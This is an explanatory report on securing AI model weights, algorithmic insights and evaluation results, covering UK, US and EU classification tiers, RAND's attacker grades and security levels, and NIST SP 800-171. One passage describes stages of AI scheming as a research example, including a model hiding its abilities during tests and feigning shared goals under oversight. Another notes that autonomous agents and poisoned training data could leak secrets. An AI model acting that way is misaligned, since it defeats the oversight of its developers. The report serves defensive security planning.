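# Preventing Leaks of AI Model and Evaluation Information: Personnel, Physical, Procedural and Technical Controls

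## What information can leak, and why it is protected

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the government bodies that test those systems, hold information that they try to keep secret. It ranges from the finished system, which can be terabytes of data, to a one-line message about its score on a test. Efforts to protect this information draw on the older practices of government rules for handling state secrets and everyday computer security at large firms. Both need some adapting because an AI developer's secrets differ so much in size and location that a measure that protects one well may do nothing for another.

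### Models, insights, evaluations and institutes

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training software shows the model vast amounts of text, images or other data and keeps adjusting a very long list of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its outputs improve. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for advice on protecting such systems, describes the weights as the trained parameters that "encode a model's capabilities". Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's permission and can retrain it to answer requests that it used to refuse.

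Some developers publish their models' weights so that other people can reuse and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) deals with these "open-weight" models and proposes releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety. Protection matters for the weights that a developer has decided to keep private.

An algorithmic insight is know-how that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American research organisation. It covers discoveries about training, such as a new internal design for a model or a better way to clean its data. It also covers techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running the finished model faster or getting better answers out of it. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

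An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might ask the model to find a flaw in a piece of software, or to answer questions that someone trying to build a weapon would need answered, and then score the replies against an answer key. The evaluation leaves behind the tasks, the answer key, transcripts of what the model did, and the results.

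Some of these tests take place inside government AI institutes, state bodies whose technical staff examine advanced models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); in 2024 both were called AI Safety Institutes. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, list similar bodies in Japan, Korea, Canada, Kenya, France and Singapore, among other places. Most have no regulatory powers (the EU's AI Office is an exception), and none competes with the developers. Pistillo and Stix consider both facts reasons for a developer to trust an institute with unpublished findings. Institutes therefore hold confidential information about other organisations' work, and they sometimes share it. The British institute shared its test results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the developer Anthropic, with its American counterpart,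 after which keeping those results safe depended on the security of at least three organisations.

### The kinds of sensitive information

The table sets out the main kinds of information that a developer or an institute may want to protect.

| Information | Form and size | Where it sits | Easy ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files, often terabytes for the biggest models | The developer's servers or a cloud provider's | Bulk copying over a network or onto a storage device |
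| Code and training methods | Anything from one sentence to tens of thousands of lines | Code stores, laptops, design documents, researchers' memories | Conversation, copied files, a screen in view of a stranger |
| Safeguard designs | Documents, filter settings, lists of blocked requests | Safety teams, suppliers, outside testers | A forwarded document, or patient probing of the live product |
| Evaluation tasks and answer keys | Files of modest size | Test platforms, institutes, contractors | Accidental publication, after which they may end up in training data |
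| Unpublished results | A number or a paragraph | Reports, slides, chat channels | A message or a remark |
| Release plans | A date and a product name | Calendars, marketing drafts, business partners | A tip to a journalist, a web page that goes live early |
| Access credentials | A short string of characters | Password stores, configuration files, staff devices | A key left in published code, a false login page |

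The size of a large model makes its weights harder to leak. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, and sending that much data over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes nearly two days. A security team has a chance to notice a transfer that long. The transfer also has to start from one of a fairly small number of servers, because no one can memorize the weights.

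Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. The idea is so compact that, had it been secret, someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. Bulkier insights, such as a complete custom training pipeline, are harder to steal, but even these usually exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal write-up and in the memories of the people who devised it, and a thief needs only one of the three. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of an insight without stealing anything, by studying a released model's answers and response times.

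The kinds of information also differ in what an organisation can do after a leak. It can cancel a password within minutes. An unpublished result or a release date loses most of its sensitivity on the day of the announcement, so at worst the organisation loses its head start. Some insights stay valuable for only a few weeks before a rival discovers them independently, though others may stay valuable for years. Leaked test tasks need replacing, since a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill being tested. Leaked model weights have no such remedy, because the copy keeps working and the developer cannot cancel it.

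Credentials are on the list because of what they give access to, which may be everything else in the table. Unlike the other items, a password itself contains no information about AI.

### How information gets out

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), which governs how British officials handle government information, defines a compromise as the exposure of an asset, intentional or not, to a person, system or device that should not have access to it. This definition covers three different kinds of event.

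One is theft from outside. A criminal group sends an engineer a link to a false login page, collects the password that the engineer types in, and uses it to copy files. Another is deliberate disclosure by an insider, as when a researcher who is about to join a competitor photographs design notes on the way out. And then there is accidental exposure: an employee sets a shared folder of test tasks to "public" to save a colleague some trouble, and a search engine finds it. (Later sections take up real incidents of these kinds.)

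Distinguishing the three matters because a measure against one can be useless against another. A stronger login can keep out the criminal group but not the departing researcher, who already has a valid login. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insider may be authorised to see an insight but not to share it, so the test is whether the organisation permitted the transfer. Training and safer default settings have a good chance of working on the employee with the shared folder, who wants to follow the rules, but very little chance of working on a spy.

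Real cases will often fit more than one category. Suppose a rival company's recruiter asks a job candidate, in a friendly way, what they are working on. The recruiter is an outsider acting deliberately, and the candidate is an insider who may give something away without noticing. The Cabinet Office allows for this by defining insider risk as arising from people who misuse their access "knowingly or unknowingly".

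How much each route matters is hard to establish, since organisations seldom publish their losses and may never discover some of them. The best evidence so far is expert judgement. The RAND team catalogued 44 methods of attack on algorithmic insights and asked specialists in AI and security, 20 of whom contributed to a workshop in May 2025, how feasible each method was for attackers of different strength. The specialists judged several feasible even for a lone amateur: using exposed credentials, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking staff, drawing on former employees, and tampering with the outside software on which a developer relies. In the team's view, these methods depend more on human and procedural failures by the defender than on the attacker's skill. The participants worried most about people, particularly employees who let things slip in casual conversation or conference talks.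 These are the opinions of a small group and not a count of incidents, but the reasoning behind them is sound for information that fits in a sentence. For example, one of the six methods that the team had to add to RAND's earlier list for model weights is looking over somebody's shoulder, which can reveal a short insight but not two terabytes of weights.

A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee material from a project that the employee has no permission to see. The UK government's call for advice also lists the actions of "deployed, autonomous agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, among the ways an attack could compromise security measures. Such an agent does not fit neatly into any of the three routes, because it has an insider's access, but an outsider may be steering it, or the result may be one that no human intended.

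### The two harms

The risk of commercial loss is reason enough for a company to guard its secrets. The public also has an interest in preventing leaks, because they can spread dangerous capabilities and add to competitive pressure between developers. Pistillo and Stix describe both harms in discussing how institutes should protect information they receive from developers.

Stolen weights spread a capability most directly, because the thief can use the model at once. A stolen insight works more slowly but may reach further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its advantage "generative" because the holder can apply the method to every later model they train. They give an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years' worth of methods would let a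 developer match a given result with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

They also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Public reports suggested that it had matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, helped by algorithmic innovations. However, DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example supports the claim that methods can partly substitute for hardware, but it is not evidence of a leak.

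This first harm is limited because a training recipe is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could sell it to someone who has them. The most worrying exception is a cheap technique for improving a finished model, since a small team could apply it to weights that anyone can download.

Test results can also spread capabilities. Pistillo and Stix argue that a report on what a model can do may reveal an offensive innovation and attract the interest of hostile actors. Other people can learn even from a bare statement that a model has done a dangerous task, because they then know that the task is possible and roughly where to look for a way to do it.

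The second harm does not require a malicious actor. A developer that learns a rival's unreleased model is a major advance may rush to release its own and cut short safety testing. A leaked result or release date can do as much damage here as a technical secret, perhaps more, because managers can act on it immediately. Pistillo and Stix take this argument from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, and they make their advice on classification conditional on its being right. The argument is plausible, but they do not offer a case in which a leaked result demonstrably led a company to skip a test.

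Neither harm justifies keeping everything secret. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell government institutes more, and sooner, so that there is time to prepare safeguards before a model comes out. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested holding back detailed results until release, for fear of feeding a race. Pistillo and Stix reply that a neutral institute that keeps confidences would remove much of that fear. Their argument depends on the institute's security. If institutes leak, the case for waiting becomes much stronger, and governments learn about dangerous models later than they should.

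There are also arguments for openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights developers should protect, and call it "highly contested" whether the wide spread of general improvements is good or bad for society. The Cabinet Office pairs its need-to-know rule (people see sensitive information only if their work requires it) with a "need-to-share", reasoning that information has no value to users who cannot access it. It also considers effort spent protecting already public information disproportionate.

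### Four kinds of control

A control is any measure that lowers the risk of a compromise. Before anyone gains access to information, the Cabinet Office policy requires assurance that personnel, physical, procedural and technical controls are in place. The Ministry of Justice's staff guide, *Information classification, handling and security guide*, explains three of these four kinds in a line each.

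Personnel controls apply to the people who have access, and include background checks, security clearances and training in their responsibilities. Physical controls are tangible barriers between unauthorised people and a place, machine or document, such as a locked room or a laptop privacy screen. Technical controls are mechanisms in hardware or software, such as encryption. Procedural controls, which have no entry in the Ministry's guide, are the rules and records that govern how people handle information, such as a rule that two people must approve a transfer, or a register of who has taken which document.

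The boundaries between kinds of control are loose, and their exact position matters little. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2024), which lists minimum controls for British security advisers, puts document registers and random spot checks under physical security, although both are procedures. No single kind of control is enough. Encryption protects a test result sent between two laptops, but it cannot stop the recipient from mentioning the result at dinner. To prevent that, the organisation depends on choosing and training recipients well, and on a rule that keeps their number small. For model weights, technical controls matter more than personnel and procedural ones, because limits on copying can do a great deal to protect a file too large for anyone to memorise.

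The Cabinet Office bases the strength of controls on the damage a compromise would do and on the capability and intent of the people likely to attempt one. An organisation therefore has to assess both before it can choose sensibly among the available measures.

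## Grading the information and choosing the attacker to defend against

### Harm and threat in one label

British officials use a single label to record both the likely damage and the likely attackers. The Cabinet Office has three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Each has a level of expected damage and a threat profile, which describes the attackers that anyone holding the information should be ready for.

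Most UK public-sector information is classified OFFICIAL. Losing it would usually do little harm and at worst moderate damage, although in exceptional cases it could threaten a life. The government tells security advisers to expect roughly the attackers that a large private company faces: insiders, activists, criminals, competent hackers and some states. Departments protect this information with commercial products rather than custom development. A foreign intelligence service might still go after it with methods those products cannot stop. The Cabinet Office accepts this risk and aims for proportionate rather than guaranteed protection.

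SECRET is for information whose loss could directly threaten someone's life or seriously damage the country's security, foreign relations or finances. The expected attackers include capable states, the groups they sponsor and some organised criminals, who may tailor an attack to one target or reach it through a supplier. The UK government warns that protection at this tier is not assured against the most capable and determined states. At TOP SECRET, officials assume that hostile states will spend heavily over long periods and combine human agents with technical attacks. Officials tolerate very little risk at this level, though the government acknowledges that no activity is risk-free.

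A single label works well when harm and threat rise together, but for AI information one can be high while the other is low. Many people would like to know a release date, though leaking it does limited damage. The design notes for a safeguard against weapons questions could do a lot of damage in the wrong hands, but few outsiders know the notes exist.

Extra markings solve part of this problem. The Cabinet Office adds -SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL information that is not for release and would interest attackers, activists or journalists. RECIPIENTS ONLY limits a document to named individuals, and COMMERCIAL is for information whose release could damage a business. EMBARGOED is for information that is sensitive only until a certain date. The author must write that date, and what happens afterwards, next to the marking. None of these markings moves a document into a higher tier, because the threat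 profile stays the same, so writing RECIPIENTS ONLY on a test report narrows its readership without strengthening its technical protection.

### American, British and European grades

Pistillo and Stix compare the British tiers with the US tiers, set by Executive Order 13526 of 2009, and the EU tiers, set by a 2013 Council decision. The tiers in each row below are only roughly equivalent.

| United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
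|---|---|---|
| No classified grade; Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) covers some of this material | OFFICIAL, with or without -SENSITIVE: no more than moderate damage in most cases | RESTRICTED: could be disadvantageous to EU or member-state interests |
| CONFIDENTIAL: damage to national security | No separate grade | CONFIDENTIAL: could harm essential interests |
| SECRET: serious damage to national security | SECRET: could threaten life or seriously damage security, foreign relations or finances | SECRET: could seriously harm essential interests |
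| TOP SECRET: exceptionally grave damage to national security | TOP SECRET: directly supports national security and needs extremely high assurance | TOP SECRET: exceptionally grave prejudice |

The US and EU define their grades only by the damage a leak would cause. The British definitions of SECRET and TOP SECRET also state how strong the defence has to be, which makes them more useful to a security team deciding what to buy. An AI company can use any of these labels on its internal documents, but they won't carry the legal force of a government classification.

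Pistillo and Stix think a government could classify the results of an AI test. The 2009 order lets American officials consider classifying information about the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. A finding that a model can help build a weapon would plausibly qualify.

### CUI

Much government information needs protection but does not qualify for classification. President Obama (2010), in *Executive Order 13556*, replaced the separate markings each agency had used for this material with a single programme called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). He wrote that the earlier "inefficient, confusing patchwork" had led to inconsistent protection and needless obstacles to sharing (Federal Register, 2010). The order made the CUI categories the only designations that executive agencies may use for such information, and it excluded anything already classified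 under the 2009 order or the Atomic Energy Act. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) revised the programme's guidance in September 2026, citing more sophisticated cyber threats and foreign intelligence collection.

Information counts as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires safeguards for it, regardless of how much harm a leak would do. A developer's research notes are therefore not CUI just because the developer considers them sensitive, but they might qualify once they reach an American agency such as CAISI, if a relevant rule applies. The category matters to AI developers mainly because it comes with a security standard for private organisations, NIST SP 800-171, which the next section covers.

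Another advantage of formal marking, according to Pistillo and Stix, is that officials could withhold sensitive findings requested under freedom of information laws. In Britain, marking alone is not enough, because the Cabinet Office requires officials to judge every request on its merits. A classification at most suggests that an exemption may apply.

### Tying protection to what a model can do

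National grades don't settle how to grade a new kind of test result. Pistillo and Stix propose grading it by the model's measured capability. They build on the idea of a "precursory capability", a simpler skill that a dangerous one requires. For example, a burglar needs to know how to pick a lock to empty a vault, and needs steady hands to pick the lock.

Their main example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. Early on the path to scheming, a model can reason about itself and about the fact that people can affect it. Later, it can work out that it is less likely to reach its goals if people discover them. Near the end, it can hide its abilities during tests, or pretend to share its developers' goals, while under strong oversight.

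Developers would agree on these steps for each dangerous capability and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. When an internal test revealed one of the skills, the developer would tell a government AI institute before releasing the model. The institute would then protect the report according to its zone. Close to the red line, it could mark the report as controlled or classify it, and could insist on dealing only with the developer's security-cleared employees. Under American rules it could also set up a special access programme, which restricts information more tightly than its grade normally requires. This would be a large change from current practice, at least in Britain. Pistillo and Stix believed in 2024 that the UK institute most likely treated developers' information as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with a COMMERCIAL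 marking, which is still in the lowest tier.

The proposal is sound for weights and test results, since a thief gains more from a more dangerous model. It works less well for other kinds of information. The answer key to a biology test may contain hazardous knowledge even if the model scores badly, and a training method can be worth stealing before anyone has used it on a large model. A capability zone could therefore set a minimum grade for weights and results, and graders could judge everything else by its content.

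The proposal is also unfinished, since Pistillo and Stix do not assign a grade to each zone and present their list of steps towards scheming as an example for others to improve. Until developers agree on the zones, two companies could find the same skill in their models and protect that finding very differently.

#### Who grades

Under the British policy, whoever creates a piece of information grades it, and only the creator can change the grade later. Other users can challenge the grade with a reasoned argument. In the civil nuclear industry, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly makes the creator responsible for judging the impact of a compromise and the likely attackers.

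An AI developer produces its own test results and has motives to grade them too high or too low. A high grade can keep an embarrassing finding from outsiders, while a low grade saves the expense of special rooms and cleared staff and helps keep a release on schedule. A government institute has no product to sell and sees results from several companies, so it is better placed to grade consistently. But it learns of a result only after the developer has produced and stored it. The most workable arrangement is probably for the developer to set a provisional grade on the day of the test and for the institute to have the power to raise it.

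In the US, the division of labour is not yet settled. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, President Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to give the government access to certain new models, on a voluntary basis, as much as 30 days ahead of their other partners. The order also directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks. These agencies could have a strong influence on grading. But 30 days before outside access is late, because the model will already have spent weeks or months on the developer's servers.

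#### Late and excessive grading

Late grading can cause damage that no one can undo. Suppose a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a committee takes three weeks to raise the grade. By then the finding is in chat channels, slides and laptops meant for less sensitive material, and the weights have remained under the old level of protection. The new grade won't protect any copies of the weights that someone made during those three weeks.

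Pistillo and Stix would reduce this problem by giving notice well before a red line. That notice may have to be very long, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the hardened facilities at their highest level of protection can take years to build and accredit. A developer that releases a better model every few months cannot wait for a positive test result before preparing a facility. It has to plan from forecasts and protect each new model at the level it expects to need until tests show that less protection is enough. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study on which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build, RAND (2024) suggests that developers could apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

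Excessive grading is harder to notice, because the people it excludes do not know what they are missing. A researcher without a clearance might have designed a safeguard against a dangerous skill but never hears about it, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning. Excessive grading also wastes money, which is why the Cabinet Office has a FOR PUBLIC RELEASE marking for information cleared for release. Employees who see the top label on trivial documents are likely to stop taking it seriously. A simple remedy is to give every grade a review date, as the EMBARGOED marking already does.

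### Five grades of attacker

Once an organisation knows how much harm a leak would do, it has to decide which attackers to defend against. The British tiers group attackers broadly. RAND uses a finer scale with five grades of "operational capacity" (OC), each defined by the resources behind a single operation. It pairs each grade with a security level (SL) meant to stop operations of that grade.

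| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
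| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that leading states care about most | SL5 |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a developer that has reached SL4 is still far from SL5. OC4 operations are fairly common, since the leading states can each run more than 100 a year.

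OC3 is unusual because it groups professional gangs with insiders. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang of ten, but already has a login. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either costs about the same. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders, and an organisation that worries about its own staff should aim for SL3 or above.

The staff figures indicate how capable an operation is, not how many people it must employ. This distinction matters more as AI systems get better at hacking. If one person with a set of AI agents can do the work of ten experienced professionals, a defender should treat that person as OC3. Budgets can also mislead, because a state that has already built its tools and its network of compromised machines pays little extra for the next attack. An estimate of what the attack would cost a newcomer is therefore a poor guide to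 whether the state will attempt it.

### How the security levels work

RAND defines SL1 as a system that can likely thwart amateurs and SL4 as one that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states, with similar wording for the levels between. It claims less certainty for SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

To decide what each level should contain, RAND interviewed 32 experts: six from government security, six from the security industry, fourteen from leading AI companies, four independent specialists who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The team listed 38 methods of attack and asked how feasible each was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each countermeasure went into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, the defence against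 an attack that scored 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3 would go into SL3, and a developer aiming only for SL2 could leave it out. The team adjusted the results after further discussion, partly because defences need to overlap in case one fails.

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with basic protection. If fifty groups try the same thing, the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher than the chance for any single group.

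Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scheme to algorithmic insights. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover the same five attackers but add measures for information that people can carry in their heads. A company can choose a different level on each scale. For example, a developer that expects thieves to go mainly for its weights might reasonably protect them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

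The higher levels are much more burdensome. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many developers probably follow already. At ISL3 employees start to notice the restrictions, though defence contractors live with similar ones. At ISL4 an employer reviews what staff publish on social media and limits their foreign travel, and ISL5 can include living quarters on site. At ISL2 and above, developers also divide information among smaller groups of people, as a later section describes.

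### What experts think attackers can do

For their study of insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sent experts worksheets two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco. Ten experts attended in person and ten remotely, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared each attacker's apparent capability with the effectiveness of the proposed defences, and strengthened or relaxed the levels where the two did not match.

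The resulting 44 methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, such as bribery or a planted job candidate
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and surveillance
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers

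Human intelligence, nontrivial access and physical access together contain 25 of the 44 methods. A company that plans only for software flaws and stolen passwords would be unprepared for most of the list. Five of the six methods the team added to the earlier catalogue involve watching or questioning people: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, elicitation in conversation, former employees, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights.

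The experts judged that an amateur could tamper with outside software, but they rated tampering with hardware as much harder. Altering a chip or a server before delivery takes factory contacts or a long physical presence, which OC1 and OC2 attackers seldom have. A small organisation should therefore spend first on fixing the weaknesses that amateurs can exploit (passwords, settings, staff departures and outside code) and leave hardware inspection until it decides to defend against a stronger attacker.

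The ratings come from people with relevant experience, but the panel leaned heavily towards security. It had one specialist each in AI research, AI safety, supply-chain attacks and radio-frequency attacks, so on some subjects the group's opinion may be one person's. It is also unclear which scale the panel used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe in one place yes-or-no ratings that they converted to five points, and in another place ratings from 1 to 5. These measure different things. If half the panel says yes to an attack and half says no, the converted score falls in the middle, and a reader could easily mistake disagreement about whether the attack is possible for agreement that it is moderately difficult.

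RAND found much more agreement among experts about OC1 to OC3 than about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5. Several national security experts also said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so evidence from known cases will make such attacks look rarer than they are. The ratings are a good basis for spending decisions about attackers up to OC3, but for OC5 they are closer to informed guesses.

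### Can anyone keep out the strongest states?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) answer no in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and they consider the attempt harmful. They favour deterrence, in which a state that races for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals can make that threat only if they can learn about the project and reach it, so on this view a perfectly secure laboratory would make the world less stable. Advocates of SL5, including those who drafted an SL5 Standard described in a later section, think protection against leading states is difficult but worth working towards.

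Past breaches support the sceptics. RAND points out that attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. It also cites the FBI director, who implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The British guidance on SECRET information supports the sceptics too, through its admission about the most capable states.

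These cases do not settle the matter. Google and the intelligence agencies have to connect thousands of employees, while a store of weights can be much smaller and more isolated. The Iranian case is harder for the advocates to answer, because the attackers reached machines with no internet connection. But they were there for sabotage, which only requires getting in. A thief would also have to get terabytes of weights out, and the defender can tightly limit outgoing data.

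The case for SL5 is weaker for insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate completely. On their panel, specialists from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought these measures essential against states. The panel largely agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the disruption.

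The claim that SL5 is impossible also conflicts with the claim that it is harmful. If leading states will get in whatever a developer does, its security cannot hide its work from them, and deterrence survives. The harm would have to come from the expense and the restrictions on staff, or from partial success that leaves rivals unsure what a laboratory is doing. That uncertainty is a serious concern because a nervous rival may assume the worst, but it is a reason to tell other governments something about the project, which a developer can do without leaving its weights open to theft.

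For most developers, the dispute affects only the last step. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, so both sides can support SL3 as a goal. SL5 may be achievable for a small set of isolated weights with government help, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it, and a developer should not promise it.

### An illustration: four items

The following grades are illustrative and do not describe any organisation's practice. A hypothetical developer has an unreleased model that has just performed alarmingly well on a biology test. The developer has four things to protect and borrows the British labels to grade them internally.

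| Item | Harm from a leak | Grade | Attacker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public coding benchmark, due out in two weeks | Rivals get a short head start | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, EMBARGOED | OC2 | ISL2 |
| The biology result, with transcripts | Others learn what is possible and roughly how | SECRET, RECIPIENTS ONLY | OC4 | ISL4 |
| Answer key to a private test of general reasoning | The test becomes worthless, perhaps without anyone noticing | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | OC3 | ISL3 |
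| The model's weights | Permanent loss of control over a dangerous capability | SECRET | OC5 | SL4 now, SL5 as a goal |

The ISL scale was written for insights, but it suits results and answer keys better than the scale for weights does because they, like insights, are small enough to pass on in an email or a conversation.

An employee could still leak the coding score, since ISL2 does not aim to stop insiders. The developer accepts this risk because the score needs to stay secret for only two weeks. If the developer is publicly traded and the score could move its share price, it should reconsider accepting this risk.

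The biology result is the hardest to grade. A statement that the model passed might need only OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but an attacker could learn from the transcripts which questions to ask and which answers work, and that could threaten lives. Protecting the transcripts at ISL4 is expensive, but the developer can afford it because perhaps a dozen people need to read them, so it can secure one room instead of rebuilding the whole office.

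The people likely to leak the answer key are a contractor who reuses the questions elsewhere and an employee who wants a model to score well. Both count as insiders, so the key needs level 3 even though its contents are harmless. A key to the biology test would instead belong in the same grade as the biology result.

The entry for the weights shows a gap between the attacker and the defence. A leading state might well make this model a top priority, but the developer has no SL5 facility and cannot build one before release. It also wants to sell access to the model over the internet, which rules out complete isolation. The developer should record the gap, have a senior manager accept the risk in writing, and use that record when deciding whether to release the model, or train a more capable one, before the protection improves.

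## Starting from NIST SP 800-171

Once an organisation has graded its information and chosen an attacker to defend against, it needs a list of security controls to put in place. NIST SP 800-171, the American standard for protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), is a good place for most AI developers to start because it is free and written for organisations outside government. It has several gaps for AI, which developers have to fill themselves.

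### What the standard is for and when it binds

*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) is the current version, Revision 3, of SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A federal agency must protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on its own computers, and must still protect it after passing it to a company whose computers the agency does not control. The agency therefore writes the standard's requirements into its agreement with the company.

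Without such an agreement, the standard has no legal force. In its FAQ on Revision 3, NIST (2024) leaves compliance to the contracting agency and makes no exception for small firms. An AI developer might come under the standard if it agreed to adapt a model for a military customer and received controlled documents for the job. The standard would not cover the developer's own weights unless they also counted as CUI.

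Companies that hold information or run a system on an agency's behalf must instead follow the law that governs federal agencies' own systems. This could include a contractor that stores test results for CAISI. For a developer with no American government contracts, or for Britain's AISI, SP 800-171 is only a model to copy, and Ross and Pillitteri explicitly permit voluntary use.

The requirements cover only the parts of a system that handle CUI or protect the parts that do. An organisation can reduce its costs by isolating those parts in a separate security domain, with its own rules and a guarded connection to everything else. A developer copying the standard could make one domain for its weights and another for its evaluation results, and leave the marketing department's laptops out of both. But a login server that controls access to the weights domain has to be inside it, because it protects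 the weights, even if it also serves the office calendar.

### What Revision 3 contains

NIST derived the standard from SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls for federal systems. NIST started with the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a set of controls for information whose loss would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It then removed controls that are mainly the government's job, that do not directly protect confidentiality, or that duplicate others. This left 97 requirements in 17 families, which the table groups by purpose.

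| Purpose | Families |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets access | Access Control; Identification and Authentication; Personnel Security; Physical Protection |
| Running systems safely | Configuration Management; Maintenance; Media Protection; System and Communications Protection; System and Information Integrity |
| Finding and handling problems | Audit and Accountability; Incident Response; Risk Assessment; Security Assessment and Monitoring |
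| Preparing staff and plans | Awareness and Training; Planning |
| Dealing with suppliers | System and Services Acquisition; Supply Chain Risk Management |

Revision 2 had 110 requirements in 14 families. Revision 3 has fewer requirements but is not less strict, since NIST merged many related ones and added the Planning family and both supplier families.

Revision 3 also leaves about 80 values unspecified. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) compares these "organisation-defined parameters" to fill-in-the-blank questions. They include how long an account can go unused before the organisation disables it, how quickly a departing employee loses access, and how often someone reviews the logs. A federal agency may set the values, and the Defense Department published its own in April 2025. If no agency sets them, the organisation must.

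The blanks solve a problem with earlier versions, whose wording was so general that assessors disagreed about whether an organisation had met a requirement. But a developer that adopts the standard voluntarily can choose values that it already meets. It would do better to set the values for each domain according to the grade of information the domain holds. For example, it might review access to ordinary project files once a year and access to its most capable model's weights every month. NIST SP 800-171 also suggests that an organisation consider disabling an employee's accounts before telling them they have been dismissed, which is sensible when the employee can copy weights.

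A companion document, SP 800-171A, gives procedures for checking each requirement. NIST allows independent or government-sponsored assessments and lets the customer choose how deep and broad they are. Two organisations can therefore pass after very different amounts of scrutiny.

### Six requirements applied to weights and results

Least privilege means giving people only the access their assigned tasks require. Many researchers need to run a model, but few need to open its weight files. A developer can let researchers submit jobs to a service that loads the weights, while denying their own accounts permission to read the files. The rule also applies to software acting for a user, so a training job should have access only to its own project's data. Someone summarizing evaluation results may need the scores but not the transcripts.

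Multi-factor authentication means proving identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical key. Revision 3 requires it for both ordinary and administrator accounts. It is probably the best single defence against a stolen password for a results store that staff open through a web browser. It does less for a cluster (the large group of linked machines that trains or runs a model), because the requirement covers user accounts. Many of a cluster's logins come from automated jobs with stored keys, which a thief could use without passing a second check. The developer should make these keys expire quickly and work only from particular machines.

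Audit logging means choosing which events to record, then recording what happened, when and where it happened, the outcome, and who was responsible. A busy cluster reads weight files constantly, so a log of every read would make suspicious ones hard to find. Ross and Pillitteri accept that continuously logging every file access may slow a system too much. A developer could instead record the first time an account opens the weights, every copy to a new location, and the volume of data leaving each server. A results store gets much less traffic, so it can log every view and download. The store's logs may need the same grade as the results if the logs capture answers or transcripts. People with access to the weights should not be able to edit the logs, since they could erase the evidence of their own copying.

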